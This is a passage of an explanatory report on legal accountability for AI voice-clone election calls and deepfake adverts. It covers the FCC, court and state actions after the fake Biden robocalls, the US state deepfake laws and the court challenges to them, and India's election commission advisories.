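Lingo put 3,978 of the Biden calls on the network and graded every one A. It first told the FCC that a switch had assigned the grade inadvertently. A month later it argued that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Lingo had graded all of Life's calls A based on a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box promising to have a verified connection to whatever numbers it used. Neither Life nor Kramer had any right to Sullivan's number, and her mobile account was with another company, US Cellular.

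In May 2024 the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls its staff had checked. Lingo denied wrongdoing and told Fortune that it had complied with all federal regulations and industry standards. Commissioners Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington agreed to the charge but warned against using enforcement to create new duties. Simington thought Lingo had probably met the industry's lax standards, since the FCC had never required anything stricter.

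The industry standard lists a "business agreement" as one way for a provider to find out whether a customer may use a number, so Lingo's defence had some basis. But the standard also requires the provider to have "established a verified association" with the number, and it is hard to see how a form signed in 2021 could verify a number that Kramer picked in 2024. Nobody ruled on the point. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to more thorough checks on its customers and the companies sending it calls.

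The right grade would have been a B, which might have led some companies to flag the calls or block them. The FCC's notice is inconsistent about how much difference proper checks would have made. One passage has them potentially limiting the consequences, while another concludes that Lingo would probably have discovered the hoax and prevented what followed. The more cautious version is easier to defend if Lingo had only corrected the grade, because a B-grade call can still connect. And by Life's count, more than half of the 9,581 calls reached the network through providers other than Lingo. (Just before the FCC announced its charge, Lingo reported that it had in fact signed 13,235 calls showing Sullivan's number, more than Life had counted in total. The FCC had no time to check this and left it out.)

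### A fine for the number, not for the voice

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for misleading caller ID information, not directly for using AI. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 makes it unlawful to knowingly transmit such information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". The FCC therefore had to show that the number was false or misleading, that Kramer knew it, and that he had one of those intentions, but not that the message fooled anyone.

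The first two points were easy to prove. Kramer had told Voice Broadcasting in writing which number to use, and he told investigators that the choice was "a deliberate move by me". On intent, the FCC found that he meant to cheat voters out of a ballot and to harm Sullivan by sending her a stream of confused callers. The finding about Sullivan looks stronger. Kramer told investigators that he picked her number because he knew she would "blow it up", and he could have given any warning he wanted to give about AI without causing people to call her all evening.

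The FCC's staff confirmed that Sullivan's number had appeared on a sample of 3,000 calls. The FCC then worked out the fine as follows:

- The usual base penalty for mass spoofing is $1,000 a call.
- The FCC doubled this to $2,000 because the violations were intentional, egregious and harmful.
- Multiplying by the 3,000 checked calls gave $6 million.

At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have come to about $19.2 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 a call.

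The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive and as a reason for doubling the penalty. But it noted that a violation of this Act doesn't depend on what the call contains. Kramer would not have broken it if he had played the same fake Biden message while showing his own phone number, but a human impressionist showing Sullivan's number would have. The Act also doesn't cover an authorised clone or an AI volunteer that calls from the campaign's real number.

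Because Kramer's message was a recording, the FCC could also have used the TCPA's consent rule for prerecorded voices, described in the previous section, whether or not AI had produced the message. In 2023 it used that law to fine Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman about $5.1 million, nearly as much as Kramer's fine, for their human-voiced calls about mail voting. The FCC must prove different things under the two laws. A TCPA case depends on the voter's consent and the type of phone, and the caller's motives hardly matter, while a caller ID case depends on the number shown and why the caller chose it, regardless of consent.

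Kramer confirmed by email the next day that he had received the FCC's charge, but he never answered it. When the FCC made the fine final in September 2024, one commissioner, Simington, dissented. The published order has no statement from him, so his reasons can only be inferred. The more likely explanation is SEC v. Jarkesy, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024, between the FCC's two votes. The Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose penalties for fraud without a jury, and the FCC doesn't use juries either. Simington's complaint in the Lingo case, that the FCC was making up the standard as it went along, is a less likely reason because it doesn't fit a plain case of spoofing.

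### Acquitted by a jury, liable by default

The state's case was the most serious for Kramer, who faced decades in prison. In May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. The charges covered 13 residents in four counties who had received the call, with one of each type per resident. Prosecutors took 11 charges of each type to a single trial in Laconia in June 2025.

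Kramer admitted on the stand that he had arranged the calls, but testified that he meant them as a warning about AI and called them "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The FCC's evidence is hard to reconcile with this account, because people who stage a warning usually want it to be noticed. On the morning after the calls, Kramer sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician later said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

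His lawyers had better arguments about the law. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, and the state had voted early anyway. The defence called the primary a meaningless straw poll to which the voter suppression law didn't apply. It also argued that Kramer hadn't impersonated a candidate, because Biden hadn't declared himself one in that primary and the recording never gave his name. The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, but Ramer wrote that they had apparently accepted these arguments.

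The straw-poll argument seems weak, since the party eventually seated the state's delegates and Biden won the vote as a write-in. The point about candidates is a bigger problem for anyone drafting a law. If a rule bans impersonating "a candidate", people could dispute who counts as one, and politicians who aren't on the ballot may have voices just as persuasive as those who are.

The civil case had the opposite outcome. The League of Women Voters, which runs voter education and registration drives, and three New Hampshire voters had sued in federal court in March 2024 under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two state laws. One state law requires recorded political messages to name their sponsor, and the other forbids misrepresenting where a political call comes from. The second applies to any call with information about a candidate or party, so it made no difference whether Biden was a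 candidate or whether the recording named him.

Lingo left the case by agreement in March 2025. Life and Voice Broadcasting settled soon afterwards and promised a compliance plan to keep similar calls off their systems. Kramer never responded, and the court entered a default against him in August 2024. A defendant in default concedes the facts in the complaint, so the judge decides only whether those facts establish a violation of the law and what the remedy should be.

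Kramer later explained his silence to a reporter, saying, "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," according to Insurance Journal. But the jury acquitted him in June 2025, ten months after the default. The acquittal wouldn't have protected him anyway. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that the civil claims came under different statutes and needed only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they were more likely true than not. To convict, a criminal jury has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

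All three voters realised the call was fake, and all three voted. The court still held that they were victims, because the Voting Rights Act forbids even unsuccessful attempts to intimidate or coerce voters. Their damages came from the other statutes: $500 each under the TCPA and $2,000 each under the state laws. The judge tripled both amounts because Kramer had acted knowingly, which brought the award to $7,500 per voter and $22,500 in all. She used the FCC's findings as evidence of his intentions. A second judge approved the award on 21 November 2025, after Kramer filed no objection.

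The sum is small only because few people sued. Kramer thought he had sent the message to about 5,000 registered Democrats, and an award of $7,500 to each of them would have totaled $37.5 million.

The judgment carries less weight than a lawyer for the League suggested when they told Insurance Journal it was a "critical precedent". Courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act. Saint-Marc assumed that they could without deciding the question, and nobody appeared for Kramer to argue otherwise.

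The order that came with the award permanently bars Kramer, nationwide, from showing false caller ID on election calls and from sending recorded political messages without naming who paid for them. It also bars him from making calls that carry a faked recording of someone without that person's consent, but only when the calls come from an autodialer as the TCPA defines one, and software that calls through a stored list generally isn't one. The ban on voice clones may therefore restrain him less than the rules on caller ID and sponsors.

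### Who has paid

| Proceeding | Against | Result | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC settlement, August 2024 | Lingo | $1 million and stricter checks | Lingo agreed to pay the full amount |
| FCC fine, September 2024 | Kramer | $6 million | Nothing by December 2025 |
| Civil settlement, 2025 | Life and Voice Broadcasting | Compliance plan | No payment announced |
| State trial, June 2025 | Kramer | Not guilty on all counts | No penalty |
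| Civil judgment, November 2025 | Kramer | $22,500 and a permanent ban | Nothing by December 2025 |

When the FCC fined Kramer, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned people like him that "we will find you and you will pay." The FCC had found Kramer, but collecting the fine was up to someone else.

### Why Kramer can ignore a $6 million fine

After Jarkesy, it was unclear whether the FCC could still issue fines. AT&T and Verizon tested this after the FCC fined them roughly $57 million and $47 million for failing to protect customer location data. They paid, then argued on appeal that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury. AT&T won in one appeals court and Verizon lost in another.

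On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, but its reason was that nobody has to pay an FCC fine. The FCC can't seize assets to collect a fine, charge interest on it, or hold an unpaid one against the recipient in its other proceedings. If the recipient doesn't pay, the Justice Department may sue but doesn't have to. If it sues, it must prove the whole case to a jury from the beginning, "as if no trial whatever had been had", as a legal dictionary quoted by the Court puts it.

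Kramer was therefore within his rights to ignore the fine, although he seems to have done so more out of stubbornness than on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department has until the end of September 2029, five years from the date of the order, to sue him, and there is no public sign that it has. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the department's choice of whether to sue as the "practical gateway" to enforcement in any contested case.

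If the department did sue, Kramer could also dispute the FCC's reading of the law. The federal appeals court that covers New Orleans, where he lives, had not allowed defendants to do this in collection cases, but the Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that they could. The government would still have a decent case. It would need only a preponderance of the evidence, Kramer's recorded interview covers most of what it has to prove, and the argument about the straw poll has little bearing on whether he used Sullivan's number to cause her trouble.

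The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more recipients of FCC penalties may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues, although companies must also consider legal costs and their reputations. Lingo had good reason to settle because its business depended on other phone companies accepting its calls. An anonymous scammer has nothing to lose by refusing, and a consultant working alone has much less to lose than a company like Lingo.

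### When the caller wants money

The New Hampshire calls still appear to be the only AI-voiced election calls for which the FCC or a state has sought to punish anyone. The available evidence doesn't show whether Kramer's case deterred others, few people have tried, or those who tried weren't found.

As the first section described, the FBI warned in October 2026 that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voter data. The caller ID law fits these cases fairly well because it expressly covers people who use a false number to obtain something of value, but the scammers can be hard to trace.

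Kramer was unusually easy to trace. He hired an American company he could name, emailed it his instructions, paid through his father's Venmo account, and gave investigators an interview lasting more than two hours. A scammer abroad would be harder to trace, because the call would enter the country through a provider that doesn't know who made it and would carry a C-level attestation. Traceback could still identify that provider and perhaps the foreign company behind it, but an FCC subpoena is of little use against a company overseas.

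A more basic limit is that the signatures don't verify the voice. A scammer who rents a number in the ordinary way can legitimately get an A, because the provider vouches for the customer's link to the number. A voter could receive a call with the best possible grade, from a number that isn't spoofed, in the cloned voice of her senator. The signatures also don't cover texts or voice messages sent through an app, because these aren't phone calls.

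Scams do give investigators some advantages that Kramer's calls didn't. His calls were over in about an hour, before anyone could have traced them. A fraud that runs for weeks gives the traceback group time to find the originating provider, and threatening to cut off that provider's traffic could then stop further calls. Scammers who want donations also have to receive the money somewhere, so the police can trace the payments as well as the calls.

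## Restricting cloned candidates in political adverts: United States election law and the courts

In November 2025 the campaign of Mike Collins, a Georgia congressman running for the US Senate, released a video in which his opponent, Jon Ossoff, appeared to mock farmers and defend a government shutdown. Ossoff had said neither thing. The campaign had fabricated the audio and disclosed the use of AI in a small on-screen notice, according to Intelligibberish's *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed* (2026).

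If the campaign had played that audio to mobile phones without the owners' consent, it would have faced damages of at least $500 a call. Federal law placed no requirements on the video, not even the notice. Georgia had no rule either, because a deepfake bill that passed both chambers in 2025 failed the following January, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker* of state legislation. Most other states have such rules, though federal judges have blocked some.

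### The adverts of the 2026 midterms

The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated adverts in the whole 2024 election cycle and more than $137 million by mid-October 2026. The 2026 figure is still little more than 1 percent of all spending on political advertising, which Dale Leal put at over $10 billion.

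| Date of count | AI adverts found | Estimated spending | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

Republican advertisers accounted for 81 percent of the October adverts and Democrats for 12 percent.

Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified adverts through press reports, searches for AI notices and the researchers' own checks for AI imagery, so it is bound to have missed some. Searching for notices finds labelled adverts more easily than unlabelled ones, so the true share with a label is probably below 27 percent. The other 73 percent did not necessarily break the law, since many will have run in states with no labelling rule or before the rule took effect for that election.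 The count also includes any advert with AI imagery, so only some of the 220 contain a cloned candidate.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target of AI-generated adverts. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video of him reading out his old social media posts. PolitiFact found that the posts were real but that Talarico never filmed the readings. The words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner, in lettering that The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* called easy to miss. Ken Paxton, Talarico's opponent, later ran an advert in which a fake Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis. The advert used remarks that Talarico had made, according to Dale Leal, and its AI notice appeared after 20 seconds.

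A law against false statements might not cover the fabricated video of Talarico reading his own posts, because he did write the words. Most deepfake laws would cover it, because they depend on whether the event shown happened.

### What a legislature has to decide

Thirty-one states had laws on AI-generated election content by July 2026, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Public Citizen's June list shows that 33 states had enacted such laws, but Massachusetts's expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's. Texas and California passed the earliest laws, in 2019.

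Legislatures mainly choose between banning deceptive deepfakes and allowing them with a label. MultiState lists only Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as banning them regardless of any label. Oregon probably doesn't belong on the list, since its Secretary of State is enforcing the law as a disclosure requirement, according to the state's public broadcaster (OPB, 2026). A ban keeps deepfakes away from voters altogether, while a label interferes less with speech but depends on voters noticing and understanding it.

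Most states with a time limit apply their rules only in the 90 days before an election, when there is less time to correct a lie. Texas applies its ban only in the last 30 days. On 21 January 2026, Senator John Cornyn posted an AI video showing a primary rival, Wesley Hunt, as a show dog, with no disclosure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The primary was 41 days away, so the ban had not yet begun. The video was unlikely to fool anyone, but a believable clip posted that day would also have fallen outside the window. A short window does little about online clips that people keep sharing until the vote.

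States also differ on what the speaker must have known or intended. MultiState found that some require proof of intent to deceive, while others cover people who should have known that the content was fake. Requiring intent protects someone who innocently shares a clip, but it gives campaigns an easy defence, because a consultant who puts a faint "AI-generated" label in the corner can say he didn't mean to deceive anyone.

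A law must also specify who can enforce it. Prosecutors are slow, and in a small state they may belong to the same party as one of the candidates. Candidates sue quickly but may do so to silence a critic. A few legislatures also let ordinary voters sue.

Most laws exempt news organisations, platforms and obvious satire. Many exclude satire by definition, since they cover only content realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the event took place.

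### Three statutes, two cloned voices

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the consent of the person it depicts and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The offender must know that it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard the possibility. AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* describes the original window, the 90 days before an election. A 2024 amendment changed this to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period from the start of absentee voting before a primary or general election. A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine.

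Colorado allows a deepfake of a candidate if it carries a clear statement that it has been edited and "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The file's metadata must repeat the statement and record the tool used and the date and time of creation.

California's AB 2839, which a federal judge struck down in 2025, banned deceptive content likely to harm a candidate, but let satirists, and candidates depicting themselves, publish such content if they labelled it.

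| | Minnesota | Colorado | California AB 2839 (struck down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ban without the depicted person's consent | Label and metadata | Ban, with a label for satire and candidates' own clones |
| When it applies | 90 days before a party convention, and during absentee voting | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | 120 days before an election |
| Who can act | Prosecutors; the depicted person or an injured candidate can seek an injunction | State officials; the depicted candidate can sue | Officials, candidates and anyone who received the content |
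| Hostile clone | Crime | Unlawful without a label | Unlawful |
| Authorised clone | Lawful without a label | Probably needs a label | Needed a label if it could harm a candidate |

Minnesota's offence applies well to hostile clones. Its definition of a deepfake includes sound recordings, so it covers phone calls as well as adverts. Disputes over Biden's candidacy and the status of the primary helped Steve Kramer at his New Hampshire trial. Minnesota's law would have avoided them because it protects any "depicted individual", whether or not they are on the ballot, and expressly names presidential primaries.

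In Colorado the same caller would break the law, because he would certainly leave out the label. The metadata rule adds nothing here, since a voter who answers the phone never receives the audio file. If the caller did announce that the voice was fake, the deepfake law would not prohibit a message telling people not to vote, though other laws on deceiving voters might.

State rules on authorised clones can differ. Suppose a candidate for Congress agrees to let her campaign clone her voice for a radio advert in Somali, which she doesn't speak. Minnesota's ban doesn't cover the advert because she consented, so the campaign needn't disclose the clone. Colorado probably requires a label, because she never said those words. The campaign could argue that a faithful translation deceives nobody, and it would have good reason to, since the required wording makes an honest translation sound fraudulent.

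Voters seem to be closer to Colorado's view. Greenwood reported that in a survey by the consultants' association, the AAPC, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 percent said the same of an AI voice that sounded like the campaign's own candidate. The gap is surprisingly small, since only the first case attributes words to someone without their consent. Voters might have been more forgiving if the question had mentioned translation or a label.

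### How a judge took apart California's law

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", released a mock campaign advert in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839, which covers people who spread deepfakes, and AB 2655, which covers the platforms that host them. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say they sued California minutes later, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and others joined him.

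Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025. Other judges can apply his reasoning to almost any state deepfake law.

The judge first found that AB 2839 was "content-based", meaning that it restricted speech because of its subject, in this case candidates, election officials and voting equipment. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate's prospects but not those that improved them. Finally, it treated speakers differently, since candidates and broadcasters could use a disclaimer where most other people faced a ban.

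California replied that deepfakes resemble defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Mendez disagreed because fraud requires someone to rely on a lie and be harmed by it, whereas AB 2839 covered content that was merely "reasonably likely" to do harm. Lying alone isn't enough to lose First Amendment protection. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), which Mendez relied on, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals.

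AB 2839 therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in free-speech law. California had to prove that it had a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. It met the first requirement because Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections. The state's examples included the fake Biden calls.

The state failed on the second. Mendez listed several narrower laws that California could have written:

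- It could punish false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation.
- It could cover only provable falsehoods about the time, date, place or manner of voting.
- It could let only candidates who suffered actual harm sue.

He also thought the state could rely on fact-checking, and cited evidence about X's crowd-written corrections, called Community Notes, and its chatbot, Grok.

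Mendez objected especially to letting any recipient sue, even over a repost, because this made almost anyone a potential "censorship czar". He also found the law too vague, and the institute says that California couldn't tell him whether Kohls's own video was illegal. He also rejected the labelling requirement, concluding that forcing satirists to use a disclaimer would "kill the joke". The institute says that the required disclaimer was too big to fit on Kohls's videos. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that he found the law both censored speech and compelled it.

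The objection to letting any recipient sue is hard to answer, but the argument that fact-checking is enough is less convincing. Community Notes can correct a post that stays online for days but can't be attached to a phone call, and California's expert testified that such false content spreads too fast for a government to counter. California also had to show that the alternatives would fail, which is difficult for any state when so few deepfakes have been shown to change a vote.

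A law that met Mendez's requirements would still cover much of the danger from hostile clones. A cloned candidate who gives voters the wrong election date is making a provably false statement about voting procedure. The fake Biden's advice to "save your vote for the November election" is harder to classify, because it implies, without quite stating, that people can vote only once. A clone of Ossoff mocking farmers would be legal under the second option on the list, and Ossoff would have to sue for the damage to his reputation.

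California appealed in September 2025, but the briefs deal with AB 2655, the platform law, so the state has apparently not challenged Mendez's ruling on AB 2839. According to the institute, that ruling protects only the people who sued. Kohls left alone a third California statute, AB 2355, which requires political committees to say when AI has generated or substantially altered an advert.

### Why Minnesota's ban is still in force

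Ten days after Kohls sued California, he and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued Minnesota. The first ruling went against them for reasons that had little to do with free speech.

To challenge a law in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which here means a credible threat that someone will enforce the law against them. Judge Laura Provinzino found that Kohls lacked standing because a reasonable person wouldn't mistake his labelled parodies for the real thing. She also found that Franson had waited too long, asking for an injunction 16 months after the legislature passed the ban. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the delay undercut Franson's claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

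Elon Musk's X Corp., which runs the social network X, brought its own case in 2025. In July the court put X's constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal was over, but let it pursue its claim under Section 230, the federal law on platforms' liability (Internet Cases, 2025, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*). X then asked for judgment in its favour, which Provinzino refused on 3 December, finding that X hadn't shown that the ban could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*).

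Her reasoning follows from the statute's intent requirement. A platform that carries millions of posts seldom knows that a particular clip is fake, and to break the law it would also have to be trying to sway the election. FindLaw concluded that the law exposes users who spread deepfakes to liability, but not X itself. X has since amended its complaint. According to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the amended complaint too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution.

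No court has held that Minnesota's ban is constitutional. It would do better than AB 2839 on some of Mendez's points. It covers fakes that help a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one, it doesn't let every recipient sue, and its consent requirement makes it resemble a traditional law against impersonation more closely. But violators can be jailed, satire has no express exemption, and labeling a fake doesn't make it legal. A judge who asked whether Minnesota had chosen the least restrictive measure would probably point to the states that only require labels.

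### Section 230: why states can't make platforms remove the clip

AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content that users reported. Judge Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, so he did not need to rely on the First Amendment. Section 230, a federal law passed in 1996, says that an online service is not legally the publisher of what its users post. A platform therefore generally isn't liable for a user's libellous post in the way a newspaper can be for a libellous letter it prints. A state can't get around this by making the platform responsible for taking posts down.

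California asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. X replied that Section 230 protects every decision to edit, remove or post third-party content, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported. In its brief, filed by the law firm Cahill (2026), X also relies on a lesser-known clause that protects services for giving users tools to filter content. The conservative legal group ADF (2026), in a brief for the video platform Rumble, argues that the law would push Rumble to remove too much. This is plausible, because a platform that could be sued for leaving up a fake but not for deleting a genuine clip would have reason to delete both. The Ninth Circuit has not announced a decision.

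Section 230 doesn't protect the person who makes or posts the deepfake, so Minnesota can still prosecute a user. It is less clear whether the law protects a platform whose own AI tool generated the clip, because the clip might then count as the platform's own content.

Federal law forbids television and radio stations to censor adverts from legally qualified candidates, so a station that receives a deepfake from a candidate's campaign generally has to run it. Minnesota exempts broadcasters in that position. A state can't rely on either platforms or stations to keep adverts with cloned candidates from reaching voters, so it has to pursue the advertiser, usually after the advert has run.

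### What Washington has and hasn't done

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in elections for Congress and the presidency. In 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned it to regulate deceptive AI in adverts. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new regulation and instead adopted an interpretive rule, a statement of how it reads existing law. Federal law forbids candidates and their agents to fraudulently claim to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The FEC said this applies whatever technology the person uses.

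This part of the statute covers very little. Collins's campaign attributed words to Ossoff that he hadn't said, but it did so in its own advert and didn't pretend to be Ossoff's campaign. Nor does this part cover an outsider who clones a candidate's voice on his own initiative, because he isn't a candidate or an agent. Another part forbids anyone to raise money by posing as a campaign, and it applies to scammers who clone candidates' voices to collect donations.

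The FEC has also been unable to enforce the rule. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and in spring 2025 it dropped to three. No penalty for cloning a candidate is known.

In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters and cable and satellite companies to ask political advertisers whether their adverts contained AI-generated content. If an advert did, the company would have had to announce this on air and record it in its public file on political advertising. The proposal covered any AI-generated voice, so the announcement would have been required for clones a candidate had authorised as well as for hostile ones. It didn't cover online adverts, and the FCC hasn't adopted it.

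The federal government has not filled this gap, and it has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to challenge such laws, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the administration still has to persuade a court or Congress to override it. Public Citizen has urged Congress not to override state laws while there is no federal deepfake law to replace them.

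So far, private plaintiffs have done more than the federal government to weaken state deepfake laws. Kohls, The Babylon Bee and X brought the California cases, and a political committee brought the most recent successful challenge, in Montana.

### Complaints and injunctions in 2026

Montana requires deepfakes of candidates to carry a disclosure, though in some elections only during the last 60 days before the vote. Before the 2026 primary, a committee called Accountability in State Government sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices. According to AI Challenge Watch's case record, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, one complaint dates from 20 April, and the commissioner wrote to the committee nine days later. The committee and its treasurer,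 former legislator Dan Bartel, sued on 6 May.

The commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints, but the court held that the case could continue because a new complaint could restart the process. It granted an injunction on 16 September. The law required disclaimers only on negative adverts, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explained, so it favoured one viewpoint over another. The judge applied strict scrutiny and found, like Mendez, that the state had a compelling interest but that the law was not narrow enough.

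Montana could fix the viewpoint problem by requiring a label on every AI depiction of a candidate, flattering or not, including authorised clones. The Montana judge did not consider such a law, but it would give the state a better argument for a more lenient test. The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of rules that make political advertisers disclose who paid, and an AI label that applies to everyone looks more like one of those rules than like censorship.

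The injunction protects only the committee and Bartel, because in Trump v. CASA (2025) the Supreme Court limited federal judges to protecting the parties who sue. Every other advertiser in Montana still had to follow the law for the rest of the campaign, so a rival risked a complaint for sending the same unlabelled flyers that the committee could send freely. In *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, Ambarian (2026) expected voters to see more AI in adverts in the following weeks.

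Oregon has the clearest case of a state pursuing a candidate. Its Secretary of State's office is investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who sought the Republican nomination in the 5th Congressional District, broke the state's 2024 disclosure law with a series of AI videos he posted on social media, OPB reported in July. The investigation is a test case for the law. Lockwood had already lost the May primary by the time of the report, and no fine has been reported.

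## Labelling synthetic audio and removing it within hours: India

The Election Commission of India (ECI) introduced its labelling rule without legislation, whereas American states have to pass a law before they can require a label on an AI clone of a candidate, and then often have to defend it in court. Between May 2024 and October 2025, the ECI issued three advisories to parties on AI. Under the third, the label on a 30-second audio message must come in the first three seconds. None of the advisories sets a penalty, and campaigns were already playing cloned voices to millions of voters when the first one appeared.

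### Fifty million calls

The best-known figure for AI voice-clone calls in India's 2024 general election is more than 50 million in the two months before voting began. One of the country's largest business messaging operators gave this figure to the magazine WIRED, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, gives the same number, probably from the same source. A company that carries such calls has some reason to exaggerate the size of the market, and nobody has published a count based on phone records, so the figure indicates only the order of magnitude. WIRED valued the trade in authorised deepfakes at $60 million.

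Parties bought synthetic audio partly because no leader can speak all of India's 22 official languages and thousands of dialects. According to GNET, AI calls cost about an eighth as much as human call centres, and parties cloned local politicians' voices so that voters heard someone familiar. Some of the calls could hold a conversation. Tech Policy Press described a sample from Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions in which AI avatars greeted voters by name, in their own language, and asked about problems in their constituency. The firm's founder, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, demonstrated a two-way caller he had built and called such callers "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes".

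Parties also used synthetic media to recreate dead leaders. In January 2024 the DMK, which governed Tamil Nadu, showed its youth wing a video it had authorised of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018. The synthetic Karunanidhi wore his usual yellow scarf and dark glasses and praised his son's government. The DMK's rival, the AIADMK, circulated an audio message in the voice of its late leader, J. Jayalalithaa.

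Other clones were made without permission. Congress, the main national opposition party, cloned Prime Minister Narendra Modi's voice for a parody of a pop song called "Thief", according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*. Someone else used a clone of Congress leader Rahul Gandhi's voice to support a false story that he had resigned from the party.

Far fewer deceptive deepfakes appeared in 2024 than many people had expected. A developer of detection software told the fact-checking site BOOM that he had anticipated a "tsunami". In *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) analysed WhatsApp data donated by users in Uttar Pradesh and estimated that AI had made about 1.1 percent of the images, mostly harmless ones such as greetings and devotional art. Their estimate covers only images, so it leaves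 out voice-cloned calls, the form of AI that parties bought most heavily.

By the 2025 election in the state of Bihar, voice cloning was an ordinary part of campaigning. For *Loudspeakers To Language Models*, Rizwan and Srivastava (2025) interviewed Raj Abhishek, whose consultancy was making videos of Modi speaking local dialects and sending them to voters on WhatsApp. He said the price of a WhatsApp message had dropped from 80 paise to 6, and admitted that the videos carried no watermark. Another firm, Leadtech, used synthetic voices for telephone surveys. Party workers collected the phone numbers by giving people calendars in exchange, and Leadtech's representative conceded that consent was loosely defined.

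### The three advisories

The ECI addresses its advisories to parties, their leaders, candidates and "star campaigners", the well-known speakers a party nominates to tour on its behalf (Joy, 2025, *Don't misuse AI-based tools in poll campaign*).

The first directive came on 6 May 2024, partway through a seven-phase general election, after the Delhi High Court asked the Election Commission of India (ECI) to consider a complaint about deepfakes. The ECI's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) didn't mention labels, but it directed parties not to publish deepfake audio or video, to remove any within three hours of learning about it, and to warn the party member responsible.

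The ECI issued the second on 16 January 2025, introducing a general duty to label. Days earlier, Delhi Police had opened a case against the Aam Aadmi Party, which then governed Delhi, for posting AI videos of Modi and his home minister, Amit Shah, as Joy reported. The third followed on 24 October 2025, about two weeks before Bihar voted, and made that duty measurable.

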